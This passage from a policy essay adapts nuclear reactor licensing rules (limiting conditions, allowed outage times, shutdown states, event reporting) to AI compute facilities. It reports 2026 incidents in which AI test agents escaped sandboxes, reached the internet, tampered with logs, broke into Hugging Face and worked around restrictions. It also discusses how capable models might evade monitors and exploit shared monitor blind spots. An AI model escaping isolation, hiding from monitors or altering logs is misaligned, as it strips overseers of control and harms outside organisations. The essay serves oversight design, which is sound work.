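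OpenAI published its own technical report, which shows that staff had several warnings:

| Date (2026) | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders responsible for incident response still do not grasp the significance of the messages in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool reports suspicious activity, and staff trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
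| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, makes repairs and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again through a different, unknown flaw | None until later |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the break-in on July 16 |
| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual activity | OpenAI stops the tests and by July 20 has linked them to the break-in |

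The sandboxes were separate, but they relied on a shared service, and agents escaped through it. Under the NRC's definition, the loss of isolation in all of them would count as a single failure. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that agents also tried to tamper with logs. A log within their reach could therefore have failed because of the event it was meant to record.

The detectors partly worked, but OpenAI had no rule requiring the tests to stop, so the staff on call had to decide. If a license had required isolation to be operable, the unauthorized internet access in May would by itself have shown that the requirement was not met, and the tests would have had to stop. Stopping might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI repaired the flaws it found in early July and the agents then found another. A great deal would have depended on how thoroughly someone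 tested the isolation before the restart.

Stopping the models also took a long time. OpenAI believed by July 23 that it had shut down every job using the family of research models involved, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to a required action. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As with the NRC's treatment of an odd pump reading, the burden is on staff to show that nothing is wrong. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. However, OpenAI set these goals itself and can change them without outside approval.

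OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behavior after studying what had happened.

### Failures that nobody noticed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models got into other organizations' systems during hacking tests that a partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. A wider search covered 481 million transcripts and flagged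 9.2 million for closer review, but found no other cases as serious.

It is reasonable to presume that a pump is operable because rounds, alarms and tests will probably reveal a fault, but nothing revealed this isolation fault. Isolation therefore needs to be actively tested before each evaluation, such as by attempting to connect out, and not presumed to work because of the last evaluation. The license would also have to treat a partner's test environment as a support system, even though the partner is not the licensee.

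A similar gap affected the classifiers that should stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day. A daily channel check comparing the total number of chats with the number the classifiers had screened would have exposed a gap this large, if the total included contractors' chats.

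Some failures would not breach an isolation LCO. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. To prevent such failures, a license would need to specify the modes in which isolation must apply.

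In response to the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a new classifier, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were to stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand. On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that its models had taken further unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

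That suspension stopped only the risky activity, as the required action for a reactor's fuel pool does. But Anthropic chose the action after the event, whereas a license would have specified beforehand what had to stop and what staff had to show before the activity could resume.

### How much the safeguards contribute

These failures matter less if the models are incapable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is a low risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend. The argument combines claims about what the models can do, how well training has aligned them, and how far safeguards would limit the damage.

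METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

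The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company has since given METR employee-level access to its systems. This access should let METR test such claims more directly.

Other evidence supports the doubts about monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, points out that Anthropic's after-the-fact review of transcripts did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored.

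Anthropic is also cautious when it claims that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undetected misalignment. A reactor operator has to answer a similar question, which also assumes that the accident happens. "Somewhat likely" is much weaker than the high degree of confidence the NRC expects.

If a safety analysis relies on the models being too weak to cause an accident, a monitor does not yet need an LCO under an AI version of Criterion 3. It will need one once the models are strong enough, and the developer may not know exactly when that happens. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggests that models are already close to that point. After studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running autonomously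 without human knowledge. A regulator could instead require the monitor under Criterion 4, because the incidents of 2026 provide the operating experience that criterion calls for.

### A draft LCO for monitoring coverage

The following hypothetical text uses the workload classes drafted earlier. Its completion times are blank because they depend on how fast harm could occur.

> Two independent monitoring channels shall be OPERABLE. Each shall review at least [99.9] percent of the actions of covered models, and no severe alert shall remain unresolved. This condition applies whenever a job in Classes 2 to 5 gives a model access to software tools. A channel is OPERABLE if it can detect a violation and alert a person who can stop the job, and has the data, computing power and staff it needs. The licensee shall not train a covered model on a channel's output.

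| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. One channel inoperable | A.1 Test the other channel with a planted violation | [ ] |
| | A.2 Stop starting covered jobs | [ ] |
| | A.3 Restore the channel | [ ] |
| B. Coverage below the limit | B.1 Pause the jobs that a channel is missing | [ ] |
| | B.2 Review the records of what those jobs did | [ ] |
| C. A severe alert that staff cannot show to be false | C.1 Pause the job and any others running the same model | [ ] |
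| | C.2 Establish the cause before resuming | [ ] |
| D. Both channels inoperable | D.1 Pause all covered jobs | [ ] |
| E. A required action overdue, or any failure not listed | E.1 Pause all covered jobs, lock their weights and notify the regulator | [ ] |

| Test | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Compare the number of actions each channel reviewed with the number the servers recorded | Every [24] hours |
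| Plant a known violation and time the response until a person could stop the job | Every [7] days, on a different day for each channel |
| Have a team that did not build the channels attempt [300] new violations; each channel must catch [95] percent | Every [30] days, and once before a new model runs |
| Confirm that the channels share no administrator, server or underlying model | Every [30] days, and after any change |

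The definition of OPERABLE includes staff because an alert that nobody answers does not stop anything. Coverage uses the servers' count as its denominator so that a group of users the monitor misses entirely still shows up as a gap. The large test comes before each new model because a monitor that works on one model may not work on the next.

The draft is hard to apply to a cloud provider that can't read its customers' data. The customer would have to run the channels and send the provider only the counts and test results, and the regulator would need a way to check them.

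### A monitor has an adversary

The main objection to this kind of LCO is that a monitor may pass every test and still miss the one violation that matters, because a capable model or a human attacker can look for whatever it misses. A licensee might then meet the condition with a safeguard that offers little protection. Pumps don't raise this problem, because a pump either delivers its flow or does not, and it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

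The contrast is somewhat overdrawn, since a reactor test can also miss a serious problem. In 1992, at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, steam from an open valve stripped insulation from nearby pipes, and the insulation clogged the strainers on the emergency pumps. Tests with clean water had not revealed the problem. Regulators and plants spent many years studying how debris could block such systems, and the NRC template has an LCO for the containment sump, from which the pumps draw water after an accident. However, nobody was deliberately trying to defeat the strainers, and engineers could reproduce the debris in a laboratory.

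Adversarial testing is the most direct reply. If a monitor catches all 300 planted violations, and these are a fair sample of what a model might do, the licensee can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 99 percent of such violations (because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). The sample may not be fair, however, because testers can plant only the violations they think of, and a more capable model may think of others. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to attack its controls regularly, which should help the tests keep pace with the models. Anthropic's risk report lists a related limitation, that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

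Diverse backups help only to the extent that their failures are independent. Reactor analysts sometimes estimate this with the beta-factor model. If each of two monitors misses a share *p* of violations, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause common to both, then

share missed by both = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of cases and their misses are independent, 1 percent of cases get past both. If half of each monitor's misses have a common cause, about 5 percent get past both, so adding the second monitor only halves the miss rate. Two monitors built on similar language models may share many blind spots. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and one that watches network traffic should share fewer.

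Developers can also avoid training a model to evade its monitors. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor raises an alert, the model may learn to avoid the alert instead of the behavior. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion, and the draft forbids training on the channels' output for the same reason.

The value of an imperfect monitor depends on what it protects. If 700 agents each attempt a violation and the monitor catches 95 percent, it catches about 665 and misses 35. One alert is enough if staff respond by stopping every agent in time, so even a mediocre monitor could be valuable against a large group, unless the agents all use the same undetectable method. A monitor is less useful against the theft of model weights, because nobody can reverse even one missed theft. A license could therefore count a tested monitor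 as one layer of protection, but should require isolation or a physical limit on outgoing data wherever a single miss would be irreversible.

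## Allowed outage times and what shutting down would mean

The draft LCO for monitoring left its completion times blank. To fill them in, a regulator would have to decide how long a facility may run without a safeguard and what the operator must do when that time runs out. Reactor regulators first made both decisions by judgment. Later they began to calculate the risks, and in some cases the results led them to allow more time for repairs and a less complete shutdown.

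### Times set by judgment

The 72 hours allowed for repairing a diesel generator come from a guide the Atomic Energy Commission published in December 1974. The NRC's bases for LCO 3.8.1 give three reasons for the figure: the remaining power sources can supply the plant, the crew needs a reasonable time for repairs, and an accident in those three days is unlikely. These reasons support a limit of a few days, but they would support 60 or 90 hours as well as 72.

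The shorter times in that LCO depend on what still works. A plant with both grid circuits out of service has 24 hours, while a plant with one grid circuit and one generator out has only 12. According to the bases, the second plant gets less time, even though it still has two different kinds of power source, because a single electrical fault could more easily cut off its remaining power.

A plant with both generators out would lose all AC power if the grid failed, yet it has 2 hours to repair one before it must begin to shut down. According to the bases, shutting down immediately could be riskier, because the sudden loss of the plant's output could destabilize the grid and cause a blackout.

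### Times calculated from risk

The NRC lets plants calculate some completion times with a probabilistic risk assessment. This model combines the failure rates of a plant's equipment to estimate its core-damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. The method comes from NEI 06-09, a guideline by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC approved the guideline in May 2007, and the South Texas Project was the first plant to use it.

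If equipment is out of service for *t* years, then

added probability of core damage = (R₁ − R₀) × *t*

R₁ is the core-damage frequency with the equipment out, and R₀ is the frequency with everything available. The guideline allows an added probability of 10⁻⁵, so

completion time = 10⁻⁵ / (R₁ − R₀)

If an outage raises core-damage frequency by 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, this budget lasts 0.05 years, or about 18 days. The completion time is capped at 30 days, and the cap applies whenever the increase is below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. A second budget, of 10⁻⁶, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before nearby residents can evacuate. The operator must use the shorter of the times the two budgets allow.

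Later failures count against the same budget. Suppose something else breaks on day 10 and the increase rises to 8 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The first 10 days have used about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the rest of the budget will last about 2 more days, so the deadline moves from day 18 to day 12. After an unexpected failure, the operator has at most 12 hours to recalculate the deadline.

The budget is fairly large, because a plant with a core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year takes six months of normal operation to accumulate a probability of 10⁻⁵. The guideline therefore requires precautions, such as postponing work on the other generator, if the plant expects an outage to add more than 10⁻⁶. The plant must also periodically review the total risk from all its extended repairs.

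The NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation of Traveler TSTF-505, Revision 2* (2018) covers the standard license amendment that plants use to adopt the program. Vistra OpCo requested this amendment for the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in its *License Amendment Request to Revise Technical Specifications*.

A plant can also ask for a permanently longer completion time. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* describes a review in three tiers:

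- calculate how much risk the longer time adds
- find combinations of outages that would be especially risky, and restrict them
- show that the plant has a program for catching risky combinations that the earlier analysis missed

An AI regulator can't calculate R₁ − R₀, because nobody has reliable failure rates for AI safeguards or a model that connects those failures to a catastrophe. But it could copy the second tier without any numbers. A license could, for example, forbid an operator from taking monitoring out of service while network isolation is under repair.

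### The risk of shutting down

TSTF-585, the industry's 2021 draft, proposed allowing 24 hours before a shutdown under LCO 3.0.3, on the grounds that the shutdown could be more dangerous than the fault. Most of the equipment in the specifications is on standby, so its failure does not disturb a running plant. But a rapid shutdown uses many systems and procedures at once, and people make more mistakes under time pressure.

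Mann gives two cases in which shutting down requires the equipment that has failed. Some of the emergency cooling pumps also remove leftover heat from a shut-down reactor, so a plant that shuts down because they have failed may soon depend on them. If three of the four power sources in LCO 3.8.1 are out, shutting down removes the plant's main generator as a source. Mann also quotes NRC enforcement guidance that calls full-power operation and cold shutdown the "two safest modes" and warns that moving between them adds risk.

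With 24 hours, a plant could bring in another crew, rehearse the shutdown on a simulator with the same equipment out of service, and arrange for other power stations to replace its output. It could also ask the NRC for relief, which is hardly possible in one hour.

The industry loses money whenever a plant shuts down, so its argument warrants some caution. Crews called off many LCO 3.0.3 shutdowns, which shows that quick repairs often succeed, but not that running the plant in the meantime was safer than shutting it down.

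*Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* (Honcharik, 2024) reports similar doubts among NRC staff, who wanted the task force to justify a new minimum delay of 6 hours instead of 1. The task force also planned to raise the acceptable added probability of core damage from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for plants that take precautions. Staff asked it to consider a separate limit on the level of risk at any moment, because a very dangerous failure can stay within the limit on added probability if it is brief enough. For example, a failure that raises core-damage frequency by 10⁻² a year takes almost 9 hours to add 10⁻⁵ to the probability of core damage.

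The NRC approved the fifth revision on January 13, 2026, according to an updated entry in the PWR Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025). A plant that adopts it must assess the risk and take suitable precautions within 6 hours of entering LCO 3.0.3. If the entry was unplanned and the assessment shows that continued operation is acceptable, the plant must begin shutting down within 24 hours of entry. Otherwise it must begin at the end of the 6 hours. The NRC's *Biweekly Notice; Applications and Amendments to Facility Operating Licenses and Combined Licenses* (2026), which summarizes an application from the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, gives a stricter rule for this last case, requiring the plant to begin immediately.

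So the industry largely got its 24 hours, but only for plants that have done the risk assessment. The general change took nearly five years from the first draft. Adopting it is much quicker, and Sierra estimated that NRC staff would need 40 hours to review the Missouri plant's application. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, but it could not wait five years for the general rule.

### Stopping in hot shutdown

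Reactor regulators also reconsidered which state a plant should be in after it shuts down. The specifications originally required most plants to go to cold shutdown, because low temperature and pressure rule out many accidents or make them milder. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the NRC and the industry recognized that accidents during shutdown could be significant too.

In hot shutdown (Mode 4), a pressurized-water reactor can still remove heat through its steam generators. One of the pumps that feed them runs on steam, so it works even if the plant loses AC power. In cold shutdown (Mode 5), the plant relies on electric pumps. To reach cold shutdown, operators have to switch to a different cooling system, and during the switch they could lose cooling or drain water by mistake. They then have to reverse the process to restart.

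The NRC approved the case for stopping in Mode 4 for three other plant types between 2001 and 2006, and its draft evaluation for Westinghouse plants covers dozens of conditions. A plant using this option must assess and manage the risk. The option is for short repairs, typically two or three days and never more than a week. The industry withdrew its request for several conditions, including excessive pressure or temperature in the containment building. One result of the change is Condition G of LCO 3.8.1, which requires a plant with an overdue power-supply repair to go to Mode 4.

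The new end state could also have given operators a way to start up with broken equipment. The industry's task force, TSTF (2009), added a note to the version for Combustion Engineering plants that bars operators from using one of the exceptions in LCO 3.0.4 to enter hot shutdown when starting the reactor.

The choice between hot and cold shutdown depends on which useful systems stay available. An AI regulator would face a similar choice, because switching everything off can disable things people need.

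### The safe state of a compute facility

A data center has several possible end states, and each removes a different danger:

| Action | What it stops | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint and pause training | Further gains in the model's abilities | The weights, with a new copy in storage | Idle chips |
| Stop internal agents | New actions by those agents | The weights, and any program the agents left running elsewhere | Interrupted work, possibly including security work |
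| Cut off outside users | Misuse through the service | The weights, and the company's own use of them | Harm to people who depend on the service |
| Move users to an earlier model | Misuse of the newer model's extra abilities | The weights of both models | A weaker service |

#### Pausing training

Pausing is the easiest of these, because a developer can first save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. A trillion-parameter model's checkpoint might be about 14 terabytes. The storage system Meta used to train Llama 3.1 could sustain 2 terabytes a second, so it would save that checkpoint in about 7 seconds.

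The main cost of a pause is idle time. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $200,000 an hour. A 29-day run on those chips costs about $139 million, so an hour's pause adds roughly 0.14 percent to the cost. The only counterpart to the stress that a rapid shutdown puts on a reactor is a sudden drop in power demand, which the operator can soften by stopping the chips in groups. The industry's argument for a 24-hour delay is therefore weak when applied to training.

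But someone can still steal a paused model's weights. If the failed safeguard protects the weights, pausing the run barely helps, and saving a checkpoint creates another copy to protect. A reactor's fuel also stays dangerous after shutdown, but its heat falls below 1 percent of full power within about a day, while stored weights do not decay. The required action for a security failure should therefore be to disconnect the storage from outside networks and lock the encryption keys, whether or not training continues.

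#### Stopping agents

An agent may be halfway through changing a company's software when it receives the order to stop, and a half-finished change can be worse than either the old version or the new one. If some agents scan for intruders or review other agents' work, stopping all of them removes a safeguard just when the company may need it. Similarly, a reactor loses its main generator when it shuts down.

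A license could deal with this by requiring developers to run security monitoring on a separate model or to have human staff who can take over. If agents may be acting against their operator, the license should not give them time to finish their tasks. It is safer to cut their network access and credentials first, then preserve their memory and logs for investigators, and repair any unfinished changes afterwards.

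#### Cutting off users

Cutting off users is harder to justify as an automatic response, because hospitals, software companies and public agencies may depend on a model. It also most closely resembles a reactor shutdown, since both withdraw a service from the public. Moving users to an earlier model with working safeguards could be the equivalent of hot shutdown. The operator would have to keep that model ready and test the switch regularly for the backup to be reliable.

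Even the earlier model does not help if the fault is in something both models share, such as a stolen administrator password. The license would need to specify a different end state for that case.

### Shutting down only the affected part

Most data centers run jobs for several teams or customers, so a rule that shut down the whole building for every fault would be very expensive. It would also make operators hesitate to report faults. The provisions on fuel reprocessing plants in section 50.36 are a better fit than the reactor rules because they let the unaffected steps continue.

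eCFR's *Technical safety requirements*, section 76.87 of the same title, has similar provisions for uranium enrichment. The NRC wrote it for two plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, that have since closed. It has three responses that a compute license could adapt:

| What went wrong | What the enrichment plant must do |
|---|---|
| A process step does not meet an LCO | Shut down that part of the operation, or follow a permitted remedy |
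| An automatic alarm or protective device fails | Keep the process within its control settings and promptly repair the device, or shut down the affected part |
| The process exceeds a safety limit | Follow the response procedures or shut down the affected part, unless shutting it down would increase the risk to the public or staff |

The plant then has to review the cause and record what it did to prevent a repeat. Section 76.87 does not require NRC authorization before the plant restarts, although a reactor needs it after exceeding a safety limit. The section also requires the plant to address shared facilities and systems, and the utilities that safety depends on. A shared data center would need the same analysis, because two customers' jobs may look separate but rely on one login system.

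A compute version might read as follows. The text is hypothetical, and the bracketed numbers are placeholders.

> The licensee shall keep a current list of the jobs that rely on each safeguard. When a safeguard is not OPERABLE, the licensee shall suspend every job that relies on it and may continue the others. The licensee shall treat a job missing from the list as relying on every safeguard. If suspending a service named in the license would endanger people, the licensee may continue that service for up to [24] hours while moving users to a backup.

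In OpenAI's tests of July 2026, the "affected part" would have been every sandbox that used the shared service, not just the one where staff first saw a problem. ChatGPT could have kept running unless it relied on the same service. If investigators could not tell how far the agents had spread, the affected part would have had to include everything the agents might have reached.

The exception for dangerous shutdowns is the weakest part of the draft. Section 76.87 lets the plant's operator judge whether a shutdown would increase the risk, and an AI company with the same discretion could claim that shutting down almost any popular service would do so. The draft therefore requires the regulator to name the protected services in advance and limits the extra time they get. A hard case would remain if a hospital depended on a model that was attacking other systems. A regulator would probably have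 to refuse protection to any service without a tested backup.

### How long a safeguard could be out of service

The 72 hours that a reactor operator has to repair a generator is a long time for a large cluster. In that time, the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples performs

4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s × 259,200 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could start training a model from scratch and pass the threshold within one repair period of the length allowed for reactors.

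| Completion time | Where reactors use it | Training compute in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Preparing to shut down, under the older LCO 3.0.3 | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 hours | Both diesel generators out | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 24 hours | Both grid circuits out | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 72 hours | One diesel generator out | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | Longest risk-informed time | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

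These totals matter most for safeguards that watch training. For agents and stolen weights, the relevant measure is how quickly harm can happen.

In the OpenAI case, agents reached the internet through a new flaw on July 8 and began breaking into Hugging Face on July 11. If staff had noticed the flaw at once and had 72 hours to fix it while the tests continued, the deadline would have fallen on the day the break-in began. OpenAI says its improved monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day beforehand, so even a 24-hour completion time could have taken up most of the time between the alarm and the break-in.

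Theft can happen even faster. Without a limit on outgoing data, a thief could copy a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, over a 10-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. OpenAI's new response targets allow up to an hour in all, which would be too slow to stop this, so only an automatic cutoff would help.

The reactor argument for 72 hours also depends on the plant being unlikely to need the generator during the repair. If a plant loses grid power about once in 30 years, the chance of losing it in a given 72 hours is about 1 in 3,600. A monitor that catches a serious violation once a week, on average, has a 35 percent chance of being needed in the same period. The chance is higher if an attacker has disabled the monitor or knows that it is down.

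For each safeguard, the completion time has to satisfy

completion time + time to stop the job < time in which serious harm could occur

The completion time here starts at the failure, so any delay in noticing the failure uses up part of that time. The values below are hypothetical, but they follow from the speeds above.

| Failed safeguard | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Disconnect weight storage from outside networks | Automatic, within [1] minute |
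| Network isolation of a test environment | Pause every test that relies on it | Automatic, within [10] minutes |
| Both monitoring channels | Pause all covered jobs | Automatic, within [10] minutes |
| One of two monitoring channels | Test the other channel | [1] hour |
| | Restore the failed channel | [24] hours |
| Detailed log of a training run, with the hardware count still working | Restore the log | [72] hours |

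Repairing one failed monitoring channel can wait longer because the other still works. In the earlier example with partly shared blind spots, losing one of two monitors raised the share of missed violations from about 5 percent to about 10 percent. That seems tolerable for a day as long as no new jobs start, but it would not be tolerable for a capable model that had already tried to evade its monitors.

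The developer can have 72 hours to restore the training log because the run would use only about 3.5 percent of a 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP ceiling in that time, and the regulator can count compute for the missing period at the chips' peak rate. If the run is already close to its ceiling, the developer should have to pause it sooner.

Very short allowed outage times will produce false alarms. A false alarm that pauses training on the example cluster for half an hour costs about $100,000, which a developer can reasonably bear now and then. Automatically cutting off a public service could do much more damage, so a license might allow more time for the operator to throttle the service or move users to a backup.

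If the mechanism for stopping jobs has failed, the operator can't carry out any required action that depends on it. The license would therefore need to require a second way to stop jobs, such as cutting power to a group of servers by hand, and a test of both methods before a large job starts.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that deals directly with stopping AI systems. It is not law. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of an export law to shut down two Anthropic models.

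The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would apply to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions by rule every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to:

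- stop inference, which means stopping the model from running
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated set of measures that match the severity and urgency of the risk. The measures range from slowing the model or reducing its compute to disabling one capability, suspending the system or shutting it down. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill leaves response times to the rules.

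A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. After determining that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify.

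The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

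#### Gaps compared with a facility license

The bill does not list training among the things a company must be able to stop, although the requirement to shut a system down might cover it. The bill's definition also covers systems that a company makes available to others, so it would exclude a company that trained a model and used it only internally.

The definition of a covered incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in, one of the sponsors' main examples, began in a structured test. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could argue the opposite, and the dispute would take time that the government might not have.

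The bill also excuses a technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company that found its shutdown mechanism broken could apparently keep the model running and leave the mechanism unrepaired for almost a month without violating the law. In reactor terms, this is a 30-day completion time with no required action in the meantime. A reactor plant can extend the 72 hours allowed for a broken diesel generator to as much as 30 days only if a calculation shows that the added risk is small, and even then it may have to take precautions.

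### An order or an action fixed in advance

With an emergency order, the government can respond to events nobody foresaw, use intelligence the company lacks, and choose a mild response when a full shutdown would do more harm. A required action in a license is fixed in advance, but it takes effect without anyone having to persuade the government that an incident has occurred.

In the OpenAI case, staff found on July 5 that agents had taken control of a shared service. If that counted as a covered incident, the company's report under the bill would have been due by July 20, a week after the break-in ended. The Secretary could have acted sooner if someone had told the department, but nobody would have been required to do so before the deadline. An isolation LCO would have required OpenAI to pause the affected tests on July 5.

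OpenAI took the service offline that day without any such rule, so a fixed action might have added little unless it also required a stricter test before the restart. For a slower or less visible danger, such as a model that conceals its abilities for months, no equipment failure would trigger a fixed action, so an order might be the only tool.

The two approaches work best together, as they do for reactors, where the NRC can both enforce the technical specifications and issue immediately effective orders. A compute license could set the response to known failures in advance and reserve orders for everything else. It should also specify how an order ends, which the bill does not. After the first 48 hours, a company that had repaired its system would have no stated procedure for asking the Secretary to lift the order. Under an LCO, the operator knows from the start what it must restore before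 it can resume operation.

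## Detecting and punishing violations

The NRC learns about most broken limits from the companies that broke them. Control-room staff log equipment failures, changes in operating mode and test results as they occur, and an inspector can compare those entries with the deadlines in an action table. The NRC also expects each licensee to enter violations of its technical specifications in its corrective action program, the plant's internal system for tracking and fixing problems. NRC staff can audit that program.

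Licensees must also report some events directly. Section 50.72 of the federal code requires telephone calls, and section 50.73 requires written reports.

| Report | Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | 1 hour | A deliberate departure from the specifications in an emergency |
| | 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the specifications require |
| | 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier |
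| Written report | 60 days after discovery | The completion of a required shutdown; operation that the specifications prohibited |

In one example from the NRC's guide to event reporting, a crew could not repair a battery charger within the 2 hours allowed and began reducing power to shut down the reactor. The crew then finished the repair and stopped the shutdown at 96 percent power. The plant had to call the NRC but did not have to file a written report, because it never completed the shutdown.

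eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires a written report to be clear to a reader who knows reactors but not that plant. The report must explain how staff discovered each failure, what backups were available, and whether the plant has had similar events. The reporting duty generally covers events that occurred within the three years before their discovery. NRC staff use the calls and reports to look for trends and for precursors of more serious events, and share the lessons with the industry. A similar rule for AI could have required OpenAI to call a regulator in May 2026, when staff first saw test agents reaching the internet without permission.

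The NRC also has two resident inspectors at each operating plant, who work there full time, read the logs, watch tests and walk through the buildings. In March 2026, however, the NRC announced changes that would cut baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38 percent, citing the plants' consistently strong performance. In September it proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would apply to existing plants, according to gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. A letter to the NRC's chairman that month, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), cited 27 rulemakings under way and questioned whether the agency had evaluated their combined effect on safety and independent oversight.

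### When operation becomes a violation

A plant that fails to meet an LCO has not violated its license as long as it follows the action table. Under the NRC's reporting guide, the specifications prohibit the condition once

time out of service > time allowed for repair + time allowed for shutdown

One of the guide's examples concerns an accumulator, a tank that injects borated water into the reactor in an accident. If the boron concentration is outside its limits, the operator has 72 hours to correct it and then 6 hours to reach Mode 3. The plant is in a prohibited condition after 78 hours.

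The completion time for a repair runs from discovery, but the test for a prohibited condition runs from the actual failure if firm evidence shows when that was. An operator can therefore be in violation before it knows about the fault. For example, a routine test reveals a broken component with a 7-day repair time and an 8-hour shutdown time, and staff then learn that someone assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier. The plant has to report a prohibited condition, even if the crew fixes the component within minutes of finding the fault.

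Often nobody can tell when equipment failed. If staff did a scheduled test on time, they may assume the failure happened when they found it, but if they did the test late, they must assume the failure began when the test was due. This rule gives plants a reason to test on schedule, and a compute license could copy it directly.

Two faults can also violate the limits together when each alone would be allowed temporarily. A report dated October 1, 2024, in the NRC's *Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance*, describes a case at the Callaway plant in Missouri, where one train of the control room's air conditioning was inoperable at the same time as the diesel generator for the other train. The plant would normally have had days to repair either fault alone. With both, neither train was sure to work if the plant lost grid power, and the plant exceeded the limits in three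 LCOs, including the default shutdown rule.

For AI, counting the time in violation from the actual failure, rather than from its discovery, would matter most for safeguards that fail silently. Bioweapon classifiers did not run on Anthropic's contractor chats for about eleven months. Under a license condition that counted from the failure, Anthropic would have been in breach for nearly all of that time, however quickly staff acted once they knew.

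### From discovery to sanction at Davis-Besse

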